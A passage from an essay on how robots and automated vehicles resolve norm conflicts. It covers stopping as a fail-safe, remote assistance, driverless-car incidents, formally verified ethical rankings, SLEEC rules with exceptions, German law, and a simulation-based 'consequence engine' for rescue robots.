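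Even if Foot is right, stopping does not always count as allowing harm. When a care robot withholds insulin, it allows harm, since diabetes was already threatening the patient. But a car that stops in a fast lane has put an obstacle there, and if a lorry runs into it, the car helped start the sequence that led to the crash. A robot that freezes with a patient in its arms keeps holding them in a painful position. A designer therefore can't rely on a general moral preference for inaction to justify "when in doubt, stop".

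Stopping can also shift risk from some people to others. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, argue that this needs an explicit justification, even when the total risk falls. Stopping in a live lane may protect a car's passengers from faulty steering while endangering drivers behind it. They also note that withholding medical care can harm patients, particularly where no human carer is available.

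They add that we tend to forgive a human driver who freezes in an emergency, because of the pressure. An engineer who programs a robot to stop has plenty of time to think, so the public may expect more of the result.

### How people judge a robot that does nothing

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues tested whether people do expect more in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015). They used a version of the trolley case in which the agent, a repairman or an advanced repair robot, can save four miners by diverting a runaway train towards one. Participants learned whether the agent diverted the train, then judged how wrong the decision was and how much blame the agent deserved.

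In two online experiments with 316 participants in total, people expected the robot, more than the human, to divert the train. They also blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. But they blamed the human more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone, even though most considered diverting it permissible.

The effect depended partly on what kind of robot people had in mind. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle et al., 2016) added pictures and found a difference between human and robot when participants saw a mechanical-looking robot, but not a humanoid one. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) ran the dilemma in Japan and the United States and found that participants in both countries blamed the robot more for failing to intervene.

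The largest test, *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (2025), narrows the earlier claims. In 13 studies with 7,670 participants, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues found that people held humans and robots to broadly similar norms. The robust difference was that people blamed humans less than robots for failing to act. The researchers suggest that people sympathise with a human who faces an impossible choice but not with a machine, though they describe their evidence for this explanation as mixed.

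I would be careful about applying this to the refused insulin, because the patient has told the robot not to act, and nobody in a trolley case has. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo and colleagues, 2023) tested a case much closer to the care robot, in which a doctor orders a human or robot nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Over four experiments with 2,150 participants, people preferred nurses of either kind who respected the refusal, and they accepted forced medication less from a robot than from a human. So people seem to blame a robot more than a human for doing nothing when it fails to rescue people, but not when acting would mean overpowering someone.

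All of this evidence comes from people reading short stories, and being blamed is not the same as having done wrong. Still, it gives operators little reason to hope that people will accept "the robot only stopped" as an excuse.

### What happened on the road

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but hit her. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles order suspending Cruise's driverless permits, the car came to a complete stop and then tried to pull over while she was still underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 mph.

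The car was performing its own version of a minimal risk manoeuvre. The engineering firm Exponent, in a report that Cruise published in January 2024, found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to move out of the lane. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after such a collision.

The car's first stop was probably the closest it had to a fail-safe. Its software had not determined where the woman was, so it needed an action that would be tolerable whether she was beside the car or beneath it. Staying still was reasonably tolerable in both cases, although it obstructed a lane and someone would still have had to free her. Pulling over was tolerable only if she was not beneath the car. The European rules don't quite settle whether a car should stay still after an accident, because they require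 it to aim both to stop and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which may involve moving again.

The same sequence went well in a 2026 case. On 23 January, a child ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, into the path of a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By Waymo's account, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, who stood up and walked to the pavement. The car stayed where it was, then moved to the side of the road and waited for the police. Pulling over was harmless because nobody was under the car. The two cases differed in the victim's position, which a robot has to determine before it leaves a safe stop.

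Stopping can also obstruct emergency crews. By August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department had logged 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work. That month it reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a badly injured patient, who later died. Cruise disputed this, saying the ambulance had a clear way past. But stopping sooner would have helped at a fire that January, when a Cruise car kept creeping towards the hoses until firefighters broke its front window.

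An ordinary car that blocks a lane for five minutes violates traffic norms only slightly, but the violation can be serious if an ambulance is behind it. The car must therefore recognise the ambulance to know whether stopping is still tolerable. One proposed change to the UN guidance (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs) would make the driving system always responsible for both detecting road safety agents and responding to them.

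On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests came in so fast that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. The company suspended its service and told its cars to pull over. It then began giving them information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

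Waiting a minute at a dark junction is a good fail-safe for a single car, but not when dozens of cars do it at once on the same streets. An action that is tolerable for one robot may not be tolerable for a fleet that runs the same software, and a threshold set for each vehicle separately will not account for this.

### Asking someone

During the power cut, Waymo's cars used both defaults together, stopping to ask a person what to do. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes delegating a conflict, which makes someone else responsible for resolving it, from transferring control, which means handing over the driving. A car that asks a remote worker whether to cross a junction has delegated a decision but is still driving, whereas a Level 3 car that tells its driver to take the wheel has transferred control. Rakow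 and colleagues want designers to specify in advance where a car may decide by itself and where it must defer.

Remote workers usually advise the car rather than steer it. The European Commission bars them from driving it, but lets them start a minimal risk manoeuvre, confirm a manoeuvre that the car proposes while stationary, or ask it to move to a better spot at up to 6 km/h. The proposed UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs similarly describes a car that performs the whole driving task itself but gets support for tactical decisions, such as whether to overtake.

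This arrangement relies on requests being rare. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars. If each answer takes 30 seconds, they can handle 140 requests a minute, which is ample on a normal day. But if 500 cars send requests at once, the last one waits over three and a half minutes, probably stopped in a junction.

The person may also get the answer wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant said no, and the car drove past while the signals were still on, according to a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board.

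Calling a person is therefore an adequate fail-safe only if the robot has something acceptable to do until someone answers. A care robot whose patient refuses a vitamin tablet can message a nurse and carry on with the washing-up, because the delay does little harm and the nurse may notice something the robot has missed. If waiting is itself harmful, the robot still needs a fail-safe for the time before someone answers.

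### When nobody can answer in time

Taking over a moving car takes longer than answering a question. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people in a driving simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when asked to do so with no emergency. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that people respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when they are holding a phone or looking at another task.

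UN Regulation 157 generally gives the driver at least 10 seconds after the request before the car begins its minimal risk manoeuvre. At the maximum permitted speed of 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in that time. The slowest person in the simulator study would have travelled more than 900 metres before taking control. This delay is fine when the car requests a takeover because its motorway is about to end, but a request is useless when the car detects a crashed van 40 metres ahead in a tunnel and will reach it in under two seconds. For such cases, the regulation relies on a separate emergency manoeuvre that the car performs itself.

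A robot is especially dangerous when it relies on a person who cannot act in time. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software registered an imminent collision, then delayed its response for one second. Uber had built in this delay to avoid false alarms, relying on the safety driver to deal with emergencies. The driver, who had been looking at a phone, heard an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

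Prosecutors decided that Uber had no criminal liability. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The safety board put her inattention first among the causes but also blamed Uber's poor safety culture and weak oversight of drivers. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". An operator with little real control can absorb the blame and protect the company and its technology, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passenger.

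Experiments have found something similar. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues described to participants fatal crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one had made a mistake, participants put more blame on whichever one it was, but when both had, they blamed the human more than the machine.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself. That seems fairer to me than punishing people for failing to react when they could not have done so in time. It also gives manufacturers a reason to make the car able to stop safely rather than rely on a person to intervene.

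### Letting the user decide in advance

If there is no time to ask at the moment of conflict, the robot could ask beforehand. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar argues for this with his tunnel problem. You are riding in a driverless car on a single-lane mountain road, about to enter a narrow tunnel, when a child falls in front of the entrance. The car can either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill you.

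Millar thinks this question has no right answer that a designer could apply to everyone, because for the person in the car it is an end-of-life decision. Medicine generally leaves such decisions to the patient, who may refuse chemotherapy or resuscitation even if the doctor would choose otherwise. A designer who fixes the car's response in advance is like a doctor who operates without consent, which Millar calls "paternalism by design". An elderly passenger might always choose the wall, while others would not, and on this view the car should respect either choice.

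Millar doesn't want cars to ask about everything. Doctors seek explicit consent only when a decision is serious enough to warrant it, and he proposes a similar test for cars, since endless questions would make them impossible to design and delay their benefits. In a poll of Robohub readers on the tunnel problem, 64% said the car should go straight on and 36% said it should swerve. Asked who should decide, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% the manufacturer or designer. A poll of a robotics site's readers is weak evidence of public opinion, but it supports Millar's claim that people disagree.

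A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks their own life, but a passenger who tells the car to go straight on is deciding about the child's life, which medical consent has never covered. Millar's argument therefore works for only one of the two settings he wants to offer, the one that sends the car into the wall.

Letting people choose their own car's ethics setting may also leave everyone less safe. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) found in six surveys that people approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more lives and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. In *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, Gogoll and Müller (2017) argue that if everyone picks a setting, many will pick the selfish one to avoid being the only altruist on the road, and everyone will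 be less safe than under a common rule. They therefore want the state to choose the setting.

European law already limits the choice. The 2022 regulation forbids subordinating the lives of people outside the vehicle to those inside, which would seem to rule out a setting that always protects the passenger. Like German law on unavoidable harm, it also forbids weighing people by their personal characteristics. Robotaxis raise a practical problem too, because someone who hails a car for ten minutes is unlikely to answer questions about whose lives it should put first in a crash.

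Millar's argument is much stronger for the care robot. When a patient refuses insulin, the risk is to the patient's own body, so the medical analogy applies almost directly. A competent patient could tell the robot on the first day to respond to a refusal by waiting twenty minutes, asking again and then phoning the patient's daughter, but never to inject the insulin by force. The designer has no better claim to make that decision than the patient does, and the robot would have instructions before the conflict arose.

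Even this can go wrong, because missed insulin can eventually leave a patient confused. Suppose a patient calmly gave the instruction last month, "if I'm confused, give me the injection even if I refuse", but tonight is frightened and refuses it. Someone must have decided beforehand whether the robot should follow the earlier instruction or the refusal.

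## Settling conflicts before deployment

Designers have months to settle a conflict that a robot would have to resolve in minutes, such as when a patient refuses an injection they asked for a month earlier. The designers can rank the robot's norms, write rules with exceptions, or change the robot so that the conflict doesn't arise.

### Ranking the principles

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, added an ethical policy to the software that controls an uncrewed aircraft. The policy is a finite, totally ordered set of principles, which means that for any two principles, either one is worse to violate or both are equally bad. Their policy for an emergency landing ranked harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property.

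The rule "Do not harm people" is too abstract for an aircraft to check. For example, moving ten metres to the left may endanger someone when the aircraft is on the ground but not when it is in the air. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier account of the system by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, therefore lists concrete outcomes for each phase of flight, such as hitting airport equipment while lining up for take-off, and numbers them by seriousness.

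The aircraft seldom uses these numbers. It normally follows plans written in advance, which the system assumes to be ethical, as *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains. If those plans fail or none applies, a separate planner proposes new ones and labels each with the outcomes it risks. The aircraft then compares them as follows:

1. It prefers the plan whose worst violation is less serious.
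2. If the worst violations have the same rank, it prefers the plan with fewer violations of that rank.
3. If the plans are still tied, it moves down to the next rank and counts again.

Suppose the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner offers three plans, with 5 as the most serious rank:

| Plan | What it risks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), breaking the 500-foot rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
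| Field with people in it | People (5), breaking the 500-foot rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), breaking the 500-foot rule (2) |

The aircraft first rules out the field with people, because its worst violation has rank 5, while the worst for each of the other plans has rank 4. The remaining plans each have one violation of rank 4, so the aircraft compares their violations of rank 3. The power lines have one and the road has none, so the aircraft lands on the road. A robot that added up the ranks would also choose the road, but if the road were blocked, it would choose the field with people (total 7) over the power lines (total 10).

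The number of violations only breaks ties. In another scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. Turning left risks the aircraft (1) and the runway lights (2), turning right risks the aircraft (1) and a member of staff (3), and going straight on risks a collision with a crewed aircraft (4). Going straight on has the fewest violations, but the aircraft turns left because the worst violation there is less serious than the worst in either other direction.

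### What a proof can establish

Dennis and colleagues checked the aircraft's choices with model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of a model and tests whether a property holds in all of them. In their scenario, an unknown aircraft approaches head-on and may keep coming whatever the uncrewed aircraft does. The model checker let the intruder appear or vanish at any point, so that each plan might succeed or fail. In every run, if the chosen plan violated some concern, every untried alternative violated one at least as serious. Verifying each property took 21 to 25 seconds and involved only 54 states, and the researchers leave open how well the method scales. Later work reviewed in *Formal Raising* (2026) extends such checks from single choices to behaviour over time.

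The proof shows that the aircraft picks the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner overlooks a walker in the long grass, the aircraft can land on the walker and the proof still holds.

The proof also doesn't show that the ranking is good. The policy takes into account whether a plan violates a concern, but not how badly. An aircraft with the ranking above would bring down a power line to avoid bruising someone, even if the line served a hospital, unless the planner labelled the blackout as harm to people. Separate rankings for each phase of flight provide some of the context-dependence Ross wanted, but only if the designers know every context and the aircraft is never in two at once. If one context ranks runway damage above aircraft damage, and another ranks noise above aircraft damage, neither ranking settles the choice for an aircraft that is in both contexts and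 must either damage the runway or make noise.

Showing the ranking to the people it affects and asking them to approve it may not be enough. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* describes a smart home that its authors programmed to follow the principle of double effect, which forbids using harm as a means to a good end. People being safe had a value of +10, and having the lights on had a value of −1 because it used electricity. When a fire broke out at night, people needed light to find their way out. Because having the lights on had a negative value, switching them on counted as using harm as a means to a good end, so the principle ruled out the evacuation.

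Each part of that model looks reasonable, and a resident could easily have approved it. The developers had missed the problem and at first could not agree on how to fix it. They therefore recommend also checking specific scenarios, such as whether the home evacuates people whenever there is a fire, day or night. These checks find mistakes in the ethics rather than in the code, but only for scenarios that someone thinks to include.

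### Rules with exceptions

Designers can also settle one kind of situation at a time with SLEEC rules. The letters stand for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. As Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe them, these rules have a default response and optional exceptions called defeaters:

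```
when EVENT and condition then RESPONSE within time
    unless exception then OTHER_RESPONSE
```

In the SLEEC project's language, an event happens at a particular moment, such as an alarm going off. Conditions and exceptions depend on measures, which are facts the robot can look up, such as whether the patient is dressed. If an exception has no response of its own, the rule does not apply when the exception holds. The language also has an "otherwise" clause for when the robot cannot respond in time.

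Townsend and colleagues wrote the case of the refused medicine in this language. With simplified names, their rules are:

```
when MedicineRefused and medicineIsCritical
    then GiveMedicineAndCallSupport within 1 minute
    unless urgencyIsLow then GiveMedicineAndCallSupport within 2 hours

when MedicineRefused and not medicineIsCritical
    then CountRefusal
    unless refusals >= 10 then CallSupportAndResetCount
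```

A robot following these rules leaves a patient alone after one refusal of a vitamin tablet and calls for support after ten. If a patient refuses insulin, the robot gives it anyway. The experiments on nursing robots suggest that many people would object to this, but the language can just as easily express a policy of never injecting a patient by force.

Translating a rule into formal language can change what it requires. In Townsend and colleagues' English version, the robot waits two hours before giving a medicine of medium or low urgency. Their formal version makes an exception only for urgency below medium, so the robot must give a medicine of medium urgency within a minute. It also turns the two-hour wait into a two-hour deadline, which the robot could meet by giving the medicine immediately.

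### Why the order of exceptions matters

When several exceptions apply, the robot needs a rule for which one takes priority. Suppose a robot waits by default when a patient refuses an injection, but has two exceptions, listed in order. First, it injects if the patient is confused and asked for this beforehand. Second, it calls a nurse if the patient is frightened. If both exceptions apply, the robot calls the nurse, because the last one that applies takes priority. If the designer swaps their order, the robot injects.

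*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) analyses a similar rule about curtains. The robot opens the curtains when a patient asks. If the patient is undressed, it keeps them closed and explains why, but if the undressed patient is highly distressed, it opens them.

A rule must specify what happens when an exception holds. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" does not imply that she misses it if she is in Rome, since she might join remotely. Similarly, "open the curtains unless the patient is undressed" does not by itself require the robot to keep them closed when the patient is undressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) warns that treating "unless" as a logical connective leads to inconsistencies, and replaces it with an explicit if–then–else.

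Even with responses spelled out, researchers interpret a chain of exceptions in two ways. For Troquard and colleagues, a later exception is an exception to the one before it, and counts only if all the earlier ones hold. For Calinescu and colleagues, the outermost exception that holds takes priority, whether or not the earlier ones hold. Both readings give the same result for the original curtain rule, but not if a designer lists distress before undress:

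| Patient | Original order, either reading | Swapped order, Troquard | Swapped order, Calinescu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed | Open | Open | Open |
| Undressed and calm | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Undressed and distressed | Open | Closed | Closed |

On Troquard and colleagues' reading, the swapped rule exposes a calm, undressed patient, because the exception for undress applies only if the patient is distressed. A nurse who approves the English sentence would probably not notice this, so the people who write the rules and the engineers who implement them need to agree on how to read each rule.

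### Who chooses, and how

Someone still has to decide when the medicine should outweigh the refusal. Townsend and colleagues propose using a decision ladder to work this out, a diagram that psychologists use to study how people make decisions at work. The left side covers understanding the situation, from the first alert to a diagnosis. At the top, the decision-maker predicts the consequences of each option and compares them with the goals. The right side covers turning the chosen option into tasks and then actions.

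They assign the lower rungs of the ladder to the robot, which can register a timer and carry out a procedure. Doctors, nurses, carers and patients handle the top, where they decide for each diagnosis whether preventing harm or respecting autonomy should come first. The ladder has two paths down instead of the usual one, with one path for critical medicine and one for the rest. Adding exceptions splits each path again, which gives four: critical and needed now, critical but not needed immediately, non-critical, and non-critical but repeatedly refused. Each path becomes a default or an exception in the rules above.

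The ladder helps people see how facts combine. High urgency is a strong reason to act if the medicine is critical, but it hardly matters for a vitamin tablet, so a robot that simply added points for urgency would get some cases wrong. Townsend and colleagues also suggest that participants imagine not knowing whose position they will be in, a device from the philosopher John Rawls. For example, nurses may think differently about forced injections if they imagine that they could be the patient.

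The paper demonstrates the method but does not test it. It leaves interviews with real stakeholders to future work, so its insulin rule does not yet represent the considered view of any group of patients or nurses.

Anyone writing such a rule first needs to link each principle to something the robot can detect. Calinescu and colleagues use assent as a proxy for autonomy and detect it through speech recognition. The proxy is imperfect, since a frightened patient may say yes, but it lets the robot apply the principle.

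### Finding rules that clash

Rules that seem sensible separately may be impossible to follow together. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to automatically check sets of SLEEC rules for conflicts and redundancies, and return the results to the experts who wrote them. A rule is redundant if obeying another rule always means obeying it too.

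Calinescu and colleagues show how a check can work on ALMI, a home robot for people with mild impairments. If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If the user falls, it must call within four minutes, but if the user does not assent, it must not call for four minutes. These rules conflict if the user falls and refuses help and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, because the robot must then call within three minutes of the fall but must not call until four minutes after it.

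Their suggested fix shortens the ban to one minute, which always leaves time to respond to the alarm. But it also shortens the ban after refusals by users who fall when there is no fire. An exception for fires would resolve the conflict without shortening the ban in those cases. A tool can find the contradiction, but choosing between the two fixes is a moral judgment. Another tool, described in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025), uses a language model to help experts understand and resolve the conflicts that a checker finds.

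Checking rules in pairs can miss conflicts. Suppose a robot must fetch insulin, help up a resident who has fallen and let paramedics in, all within two minutes, and each task takes one minute. It can do any two in time but not all three.

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that checks a whole set of rules at once for conflicts. The tool also checks whether the rules are too restrictive to let the robot do its job, or allow behaviour people want to prevent. In nine case studies, teams that included lawyers, ethicists and engineers used it on 233 rules and found 62 issues.

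The ALMI rules are also too restrictive. A person lying unconscious on the floor cannot assent, so the robot is not allowed to call for help. Applying the ban only when the user is responsive fixes this, but the robot then needs a way to tell, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

A robot may not follow its rules even if they are consistent, so engineers can also check a model of the robot against them. In one of Calinescu and colleagues' examples, a team has accidentally designed ALMI to finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The verification tool finds a run in which the user falls while ALMI is fetching ingredients, and ALMI calls for help too late. The team can then correct the design before anyone lives with the robot.

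### Removing the conflict

Giving ALMI a way to detect whether someone is responsive removes a conflict, so designers don't have to decide who should lose. Rakow and colleagues develop this approach for automated vehicles. In their model, a vehicle has goals, beliefs and available actions. It faces a conflict when, given its beliefs, no strategy clearly satisfies its goals better than the others. Designers can therefore remove a conflict by changing the vehicle's beliefs, actions or goals.

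For example, a self-driving car may be designed to arrive on time without making cyclists uncomfortable. It passes them at a legal distance that they still find intimidating, but it cannot detect their discomfort, so it cannot detect the conflict between its goals. The designers could add sensors that pick up signs of discomfort, forbid the car from passing closely, or let it arrive later.

To find such conflicts, Rakow and colleagues suggest building a simple model of the car and the people around it, with deliberately rough assumptions about what those people value. A program then searches the model for situations where goals clash, and the designers show these to the people concerned. Cyclists might explain that they mind noise and splashed water as well as how close the car passes, and the designers can add these concerns to the model.

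Lower speed can also prevent conflicts, such as the one facing the car that rounded a bend too fast to stop for a crashed van. A designer can limit speed so that the car can always stop within the distance it can see, as many driving codes require of people. The car will take longer to arrive, but it will seldom have to choose between hitting the van and hitting the people on the verge.

A robot with a narrower task can decide more for itself. In another of Rakow and colleagues' examples, a car on a motorway in normal traffic can decide how to balance emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow. If it is at least 85% confident that the trip will take over 20% longer than planned, it asks the driver. If it is at least 70% confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

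Redesigning a robot to avoid a conflict is close to Marcus's idea that people should arrange their lives so that their obligations do not conflict. However, the redesign may create a new conflict or move the old one elsewhere. A microphone that helps a care robot recognise distress also records private conversations. A robot that can only remind a patient about insulin will never force an injection, but the patient may still come to harm if no nurse is available. Removing the robot's ability to inject is reasonable only if someone else is responsible for what happens when the patient refuses.

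### How German law handles unavoidable harm

Germany has used both rankings and redesign in its rules for driverless cars. In 2017, an ethics commission set up by the transport ministry published twenty rules for automated and connected driving. One calls for technology that prevents critical situations, including dilemmas. Its suggestions include restricting cars to controllable traffic environments, improving sensors and brakes, and building smarter roads.

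When harm is still unavoidable, the code ranks human life above animals and property. It forbids distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though it accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The ban on offsetting has roots in German constitutional law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the law treated the passengers as mere objects for saving others.

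The code gives no rule for how a car should choose between one human life and another. The commission holds that such decisions depend on the actual situation and on how the people involved behave, so nobody can clearly standardise them or program them in a way that is ethically beyond question. Rakow and colleagues cite the commission's view as a reason to limit which conflicts a car may resolve by itself.

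Germany made part of this binding law in 2021. Its autonomous driving law requires a car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority when the car cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another. If human lives are at risk whatever the car does, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The law also limits the cars to approved areas.

The same law covers a much more common conflict. If a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must be able to put itself into a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. The car therefore has both a fail-safe and a person to ask, which works well when it is waiting behind a lorry.

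The statute leaves open whether a car should hit one person to avoid hitting five. The code's position on numbers is hard to apply because a car that minimises injuries across all crashes will sometimes hit one person instead of several. It is also unclear whether a motorcyclist's helmet counts as a personal characteristic. In these dilemmas, the car's software will still influence what the car does, even if nobody programmed a rule for them. Refusing to standardise these decisions avoids official approval of a particular victim, but it may leave the outcome to code that engineers wrote for other purposes.

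The European regulation of 2022 also leaves open whether the number of people at risk should count. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but sets no order of priority for unavoidable crashes.

### How much can designers settle in advance?

The main advantage of deciding early is that designers have time to consult patients and lawyers, test a rule on difficult cases and change their minds. A robot that is already lifting a patient cannot do this. Written decisions also make it easier to hold people accountable. If a robot injects someone against their will, investigators can find out which rule was responsible and who approved it. Engineers can also prove properties of a fixed policy before it affects anyone, as the aircraft and ALMI examples show.

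The most obvious objection is that nobody can foresee every case. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and Townsend and colleagues admit that people using their method may miss exceptions. The checking tools don't solve this, because they can test rules only against concerns that someone has listed.

Rankings are less vulnerable to this objection than detailed rules. Designers don't need a separate rule for an intruder that keeps coming after every evasive turn, as long as the planner can label each new plan with the outcomes it risks. Designers can also learn from experience. Rakow and colleagues suggest recording what the car was doing when a cyclist complains, then using the record to improve the design. That works for splashed water, but the first mistake caused by a missing exception about insulin could be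 fatal, so designers should put most of their effort into finding exceptions of that kind. Even complete rules need software to apply them during operation. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) demonstrates such software on a humanoid robot.

A second objection is that the number of combinations grows too quickly. Rules that depend on twenty yes-or-no facts can distinguish over a million situations. Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given obligation is co-NP-complete, like checking a plan against do-no-harm, though rules restricted to a simpler form are easy to check. The tools could handle the nine case studies, which averaged about 26 rules each. It is less clear whether they could handle a robot with thousands of rules as well, and narrowing the robot's task may help more than speeding up the checker.

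The hardest objection is that people may disagree about the ranking itself. A nurse who puts health first and a patient who puts autonomy first may still disagree after more time to deliberate. If the choice affects only the patient, the patient can make it, but this doesn't work for a car that must divide risk between its passenger and a pedestrian. The law can impose an answer in such cases, although the German rules show that lawmakers may decline to do so in the most difficult ones.

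Calinescu and colleagues accept that some disagreements will remain, and regard cancelling the robot as a good outcome if its stakeholders cannot agree on its requirements. This is sensible for a robot that would force injections on people. But cancelling also harms people, such as a patient who lives alone and would have preferred a robot with disputed rules to no help at night.

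## Settling conflicts during operation

Designers who write rules in advance have to guess which facts will matter. A robot at work can check some of them, such as where a patient is standing or how fast a car is approaching. In runtime resolution, the robot uses what it senses to predict the result of each available action, then compares the results. People still have to supply the scores or priorities for the comparison, but they don't need to write an exception for every situation.

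### Simulating each action first

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small robot a "consequence engine", a simulator containing a model of the robot and its surroundings. The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. For each possible next action, it simulates what happens if the robot takes that action while everyone else continues on their way, then scores the danger to the robot and to each of the others. In their example, 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into a hole.

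Suppose the robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground, and the robot has four options:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight on | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The robot then picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, it picks an action that is safe for itself. Here the person scores 4 if the robot turns right and 10 otherwise, so the robot turns right and bumps into them before they reach the hole. A robot that treated standing still as its fail-safe would have stayed undamaged and let the person fall.

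Winfield and colleagues point out that the rule resembles Asimov's first law, but they don't claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

### One person in danger, then two

The test of the consequence engine used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Robot A had the engine, and robot H stood in for a human. H could not detect the hole, but it swerved to avoid other robots, so A could rescue it by getting in its way. Every half second, a laptop simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves by A.

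By itself, A always steered around the hole. When H headed for the hole, A left its route, deflected H and then continued to its destination. It succeeded in every run, though the researchers don't report the number of runs.

They then added a second stand-in human, H2, and started both at the same distance from the hole. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), an article by Winfield, gives the results of 33 runs:

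| Rescued by A | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

A therefore rescued at least one of them in 58% of the runs, and 22 of the 66 endangered robots overall. It would probably have rescued at least 33 if it had picked one at the start of each run and kept heading for it, since Winfield says there was clearly time to reach one.

In the videos, A sometimes dithered. It would start towards one robot, almost immediately detect the danger to the other, and turn round. Every half second, the engine started again from the current positions and kept no record of which rescue A had begun. When H and H2 were in nearly equal danger, a small change in position could reverse the choice. In one run, A detected danger to both at 5.7 seconds and by 10.5 seconds could no longer save either, so it had about ten cycles to choose.

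Deciding afresh is useful in other respects. The engine predicts that H will keep moving in a straight line at a constant speed. Real robots don't quite do that, so each new cycle corrects the error. If A had stuck to its first prediction, it might have missed H. A better remedy would be to keep updating the predictions but change course only if the other rescue had become clearly better, after allowing for the time lost in turning. A could do this without judging whether H matters more than H2.

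The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so by chance A occasionally detected danger to either H or H2 first and saved that robot. Winfield and colleagues had considered programming a rule for choosing between the two, but left it out because they thought ethicists should decide on such a rule, which is reasonable. But without one, A rescued neither robot in 14 runs, and it is hard to think of an ethical theory that would recommend that outcome.

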